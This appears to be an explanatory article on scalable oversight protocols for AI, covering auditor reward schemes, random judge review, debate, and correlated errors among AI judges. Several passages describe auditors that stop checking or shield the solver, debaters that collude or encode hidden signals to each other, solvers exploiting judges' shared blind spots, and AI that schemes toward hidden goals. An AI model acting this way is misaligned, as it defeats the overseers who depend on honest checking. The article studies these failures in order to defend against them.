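With c = 1, a = 0.1 and f = 0.5, 60% of answers are good. With Ω = 0.2 and P = 1, the auditor checks 20% of all answers. If developers double the penalty P, the auditor checks only 10%, and the share of good answers stays at 60% because the solver's behaviour at the balance point depends on the auditor's rewards. To get 90% good answers, developers would have to raise c, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 1 to 5.5.

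Training doesn't generally settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards as it proceeds. They tested this on programming problems with two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to make the program fail or declined to object. Under one plausible set of fixed rewards, the solver improved, catches became rarer and the auditor stopped checking. Partway through training, it declined to object 99.7% of the time.

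When an algorithm instead kept choosing among eight sets of rewards based on the results, the share of all trials on held-out problems that ended in a wrong program, counting trials in which the solver declined to answer, fell from 62% to 29%. Under fixed rewards, the share stayed at about 60%. Much of the drop came from the solver declining to answer, and on a separate benchmark it solved fewer problems than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. However, it tended to decline problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, 86% of the programs failed, compared with 58% when it had to answer every problem. They trained each version only once.

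### Random review and the judge's own errors

In these experiments, the researchers could run tests to find out whether a program was correct. For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a third party, a judge, who may be a person or a debate:

1. The solver submits an answer or declines.
2. The auditor flags the answer if it seems wrong.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with probability ρ.
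4. The rewards depend on the flag and on the judge's verdict, if there is one. The solver and the auditor can both lose reward if the judge finds an error that the auditor missed.

The random choice comes after the answer and the flag, and neither AI system can see it in advance. Every submitted answer therefore reaches the judge with probability at least ρ, whatever the auditor does. An auditor that never flags anything, whether from laziness or to protect the solver, cannot keep errors from the judge altogether.

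Random review does not always give the solver a reason to answer well. Suppose the auditor flags nothing, the random review rate ρ is 10%, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers she sees and 5% of the right ones. The solver is then penalised for 8% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones. Because the difference is only 7.5 percentage points, the penalty must be more than 13 times the solver's gain from a bad answer to deter it from giving one.

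Random review also lets developers estimate how often the solver is wrong. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge rejects 80 of those. She also reviews a random 90 of the 900 unflagged answers and rejects nine. Each of those nine stands for ten, because she saw only a tenth of that group, so the estimate is 80 + 90, or 170 wrong answers in 1,000 (17%). Her raw rejection rate, 89 out of 190, or 47%, would be too high because most of the answers she saw were ones the auditor had flagged.

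But the estimate of 17% is only as accurate as the judge's verdicts. Suppose another 50 unflagged answers depend on the false belief that travellers to Bali need no passport, and the judge shares that belief. She approves these answers whenever she sees them, so the estimate stays at 17% although the true figure is 22%. Setting ρ to 1, so that she reviews every answer, would not correct it. No penalty would deter the solver from giving such answers either, because the judge rejects them no more often than right ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate measures value by the judge's verdicts, not by true correctness.

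### Debaters who would rather lose

A debater who lets the other's mistakes pass is like an auditor that stops checking. Engels and colleagues assign their debaters opposite answers, but acknowledge that real debaters might collaborate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that if one debater's gain is no longer the other's loss, the two have an incentive to cooperate, which may reduce accuracy.

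Suppose Alice defends a false claim and Bob knows how to refute it. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets nothing, so Bob should refute her. Now suppose it is also worth v to each debater if the judge accepts the false claim. Bob gets 1 if he refutes Alice and v if he argues badly and loses, so he will let her win if v is greater than 1.

Developers choose the reward for winning, but they don't know v. The two debaters are often copies of one model, as they were at Google DeepMind, so if one acquired an aim in training, the other probably has it too. They may be able to cooperate without communicating, since each can predict what a copy of itself would do.

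If the debaters do need to communicate, they can do so through the debate itself. Holland and colleagues analyse debaters who report probabilities, and show that one of them can encode information in distortions too small for the judge to penalise. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They measured what such a transcript reveals to the judge, but the other debater reads the same reports and could receive the information too. They propose looking for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which limits this kind of signal but not every kind.

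Economists have met the same problem with police and inspectors. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1974 proposal to reward enforcers enough that they would not gain by colluding. In debate, that would mean making the reward for winning larger than v. Developers could also investigate a random sample of debates using slower methods, especially debates in which one side gave up easily. Like random review, this would work only if the investigators could recognise the false claim.

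Cooperation between assistants can also help the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for it. Non-expert models judging the result were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This is good evidence that a contest can waste the knowledge of honest assistants. However, the agents were told to look for the truth, and the method provides no protection against assistants that try to mislead the judge.

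Two debaters can also unintentionally fail to check each other. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes transcripts in which debaters repeated each other's arguments almost word for word instead of verifying them. A judge who mistook this repetition for independent confirmation would be more confident than the evidence allowed.

### Errors that both sides share

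Suppose a judge overlooks 10% of wrong answers and a critic also overlooks 10%. Assume that the judge always accepts a valid objection, so a wrong answer gets through only if both miss the error. If each misses a fraction q and the correlation between their errors is r, the fraction that gets through is

q² + r × q(1 − q).

| Correlation between their errors | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|
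| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The judge and the critic are equally good in every row, so testing them separately would not show which row applies. With a correlation of 1, the critic adds nothing. A solver trained against both will also tend to find the errors they both miss, because those errors still earn a reward.

The two middle values come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing between two responses. They did not study judges paired with critics, so the table only illustrates how much such correlations could matter. For ten judges built from five small models, the average correlation was 0.21. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

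n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

This number measures how much the judges' average error rate varies by chance, not how accurate a majority vote will be. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Those three models come from different companies, so using judges from several suppliers is not enough to make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger correlations among accurate models on one of their two datasets, but strong models from different companies shared errors about as much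 as models from one company did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and a different, cheaper kind of AI judge.

The correlation between strong models' errors and weak models' errors was only 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority of the eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges together. Developers who want judges whose errors are independent may therefore have to accept less accurate judges.

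Human overseers and their assistants can share errors too. If people reward an assistant for answers that contain a mistake they cannot see, it learns to make that mistake. When they later ask it to check someone else's work, it may miss the same mistakes they do.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that shared errors cause trouble even when every single judgment is sound. They imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. All ten depend on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of missing a successor that is scheming. If the papers failed independently, all ten would miss it only once in ten billion cases. But suppose the shared theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case every paper misses it. Each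 paper can still have a 10% chance of failing, but the chance that all ten fail together is now 5%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would not reduce it.

An overseer could correctly judge that each of these ten papers has a 90% chance of detecting scheming, and still approve a dangerous system because she multiplied the ten chances of failure as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols don't prevent this mistake. In debate, the conclusion usually follows logically from the parts, but an overall estimate of risk combines many uncertain findings, and the overseer has to know how they depend on each other. A debater could point out that the papers rely on the same theory, but only if it noticed. If it didn't, the other debater or the judge may miss it for the same reason.

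The dependence can also be hard to measure. Groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do, and the pattern can change suddenly when a new model acquires an ability that many papers had ruled out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can predict sets of related events, and using diagrams from safety engineering that show how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Developers could also base the estimate on a few key papers, so that there are fewer connections to understand. But if an agent selects those papers, the overseer has to trust its judgment of which evidence matters.
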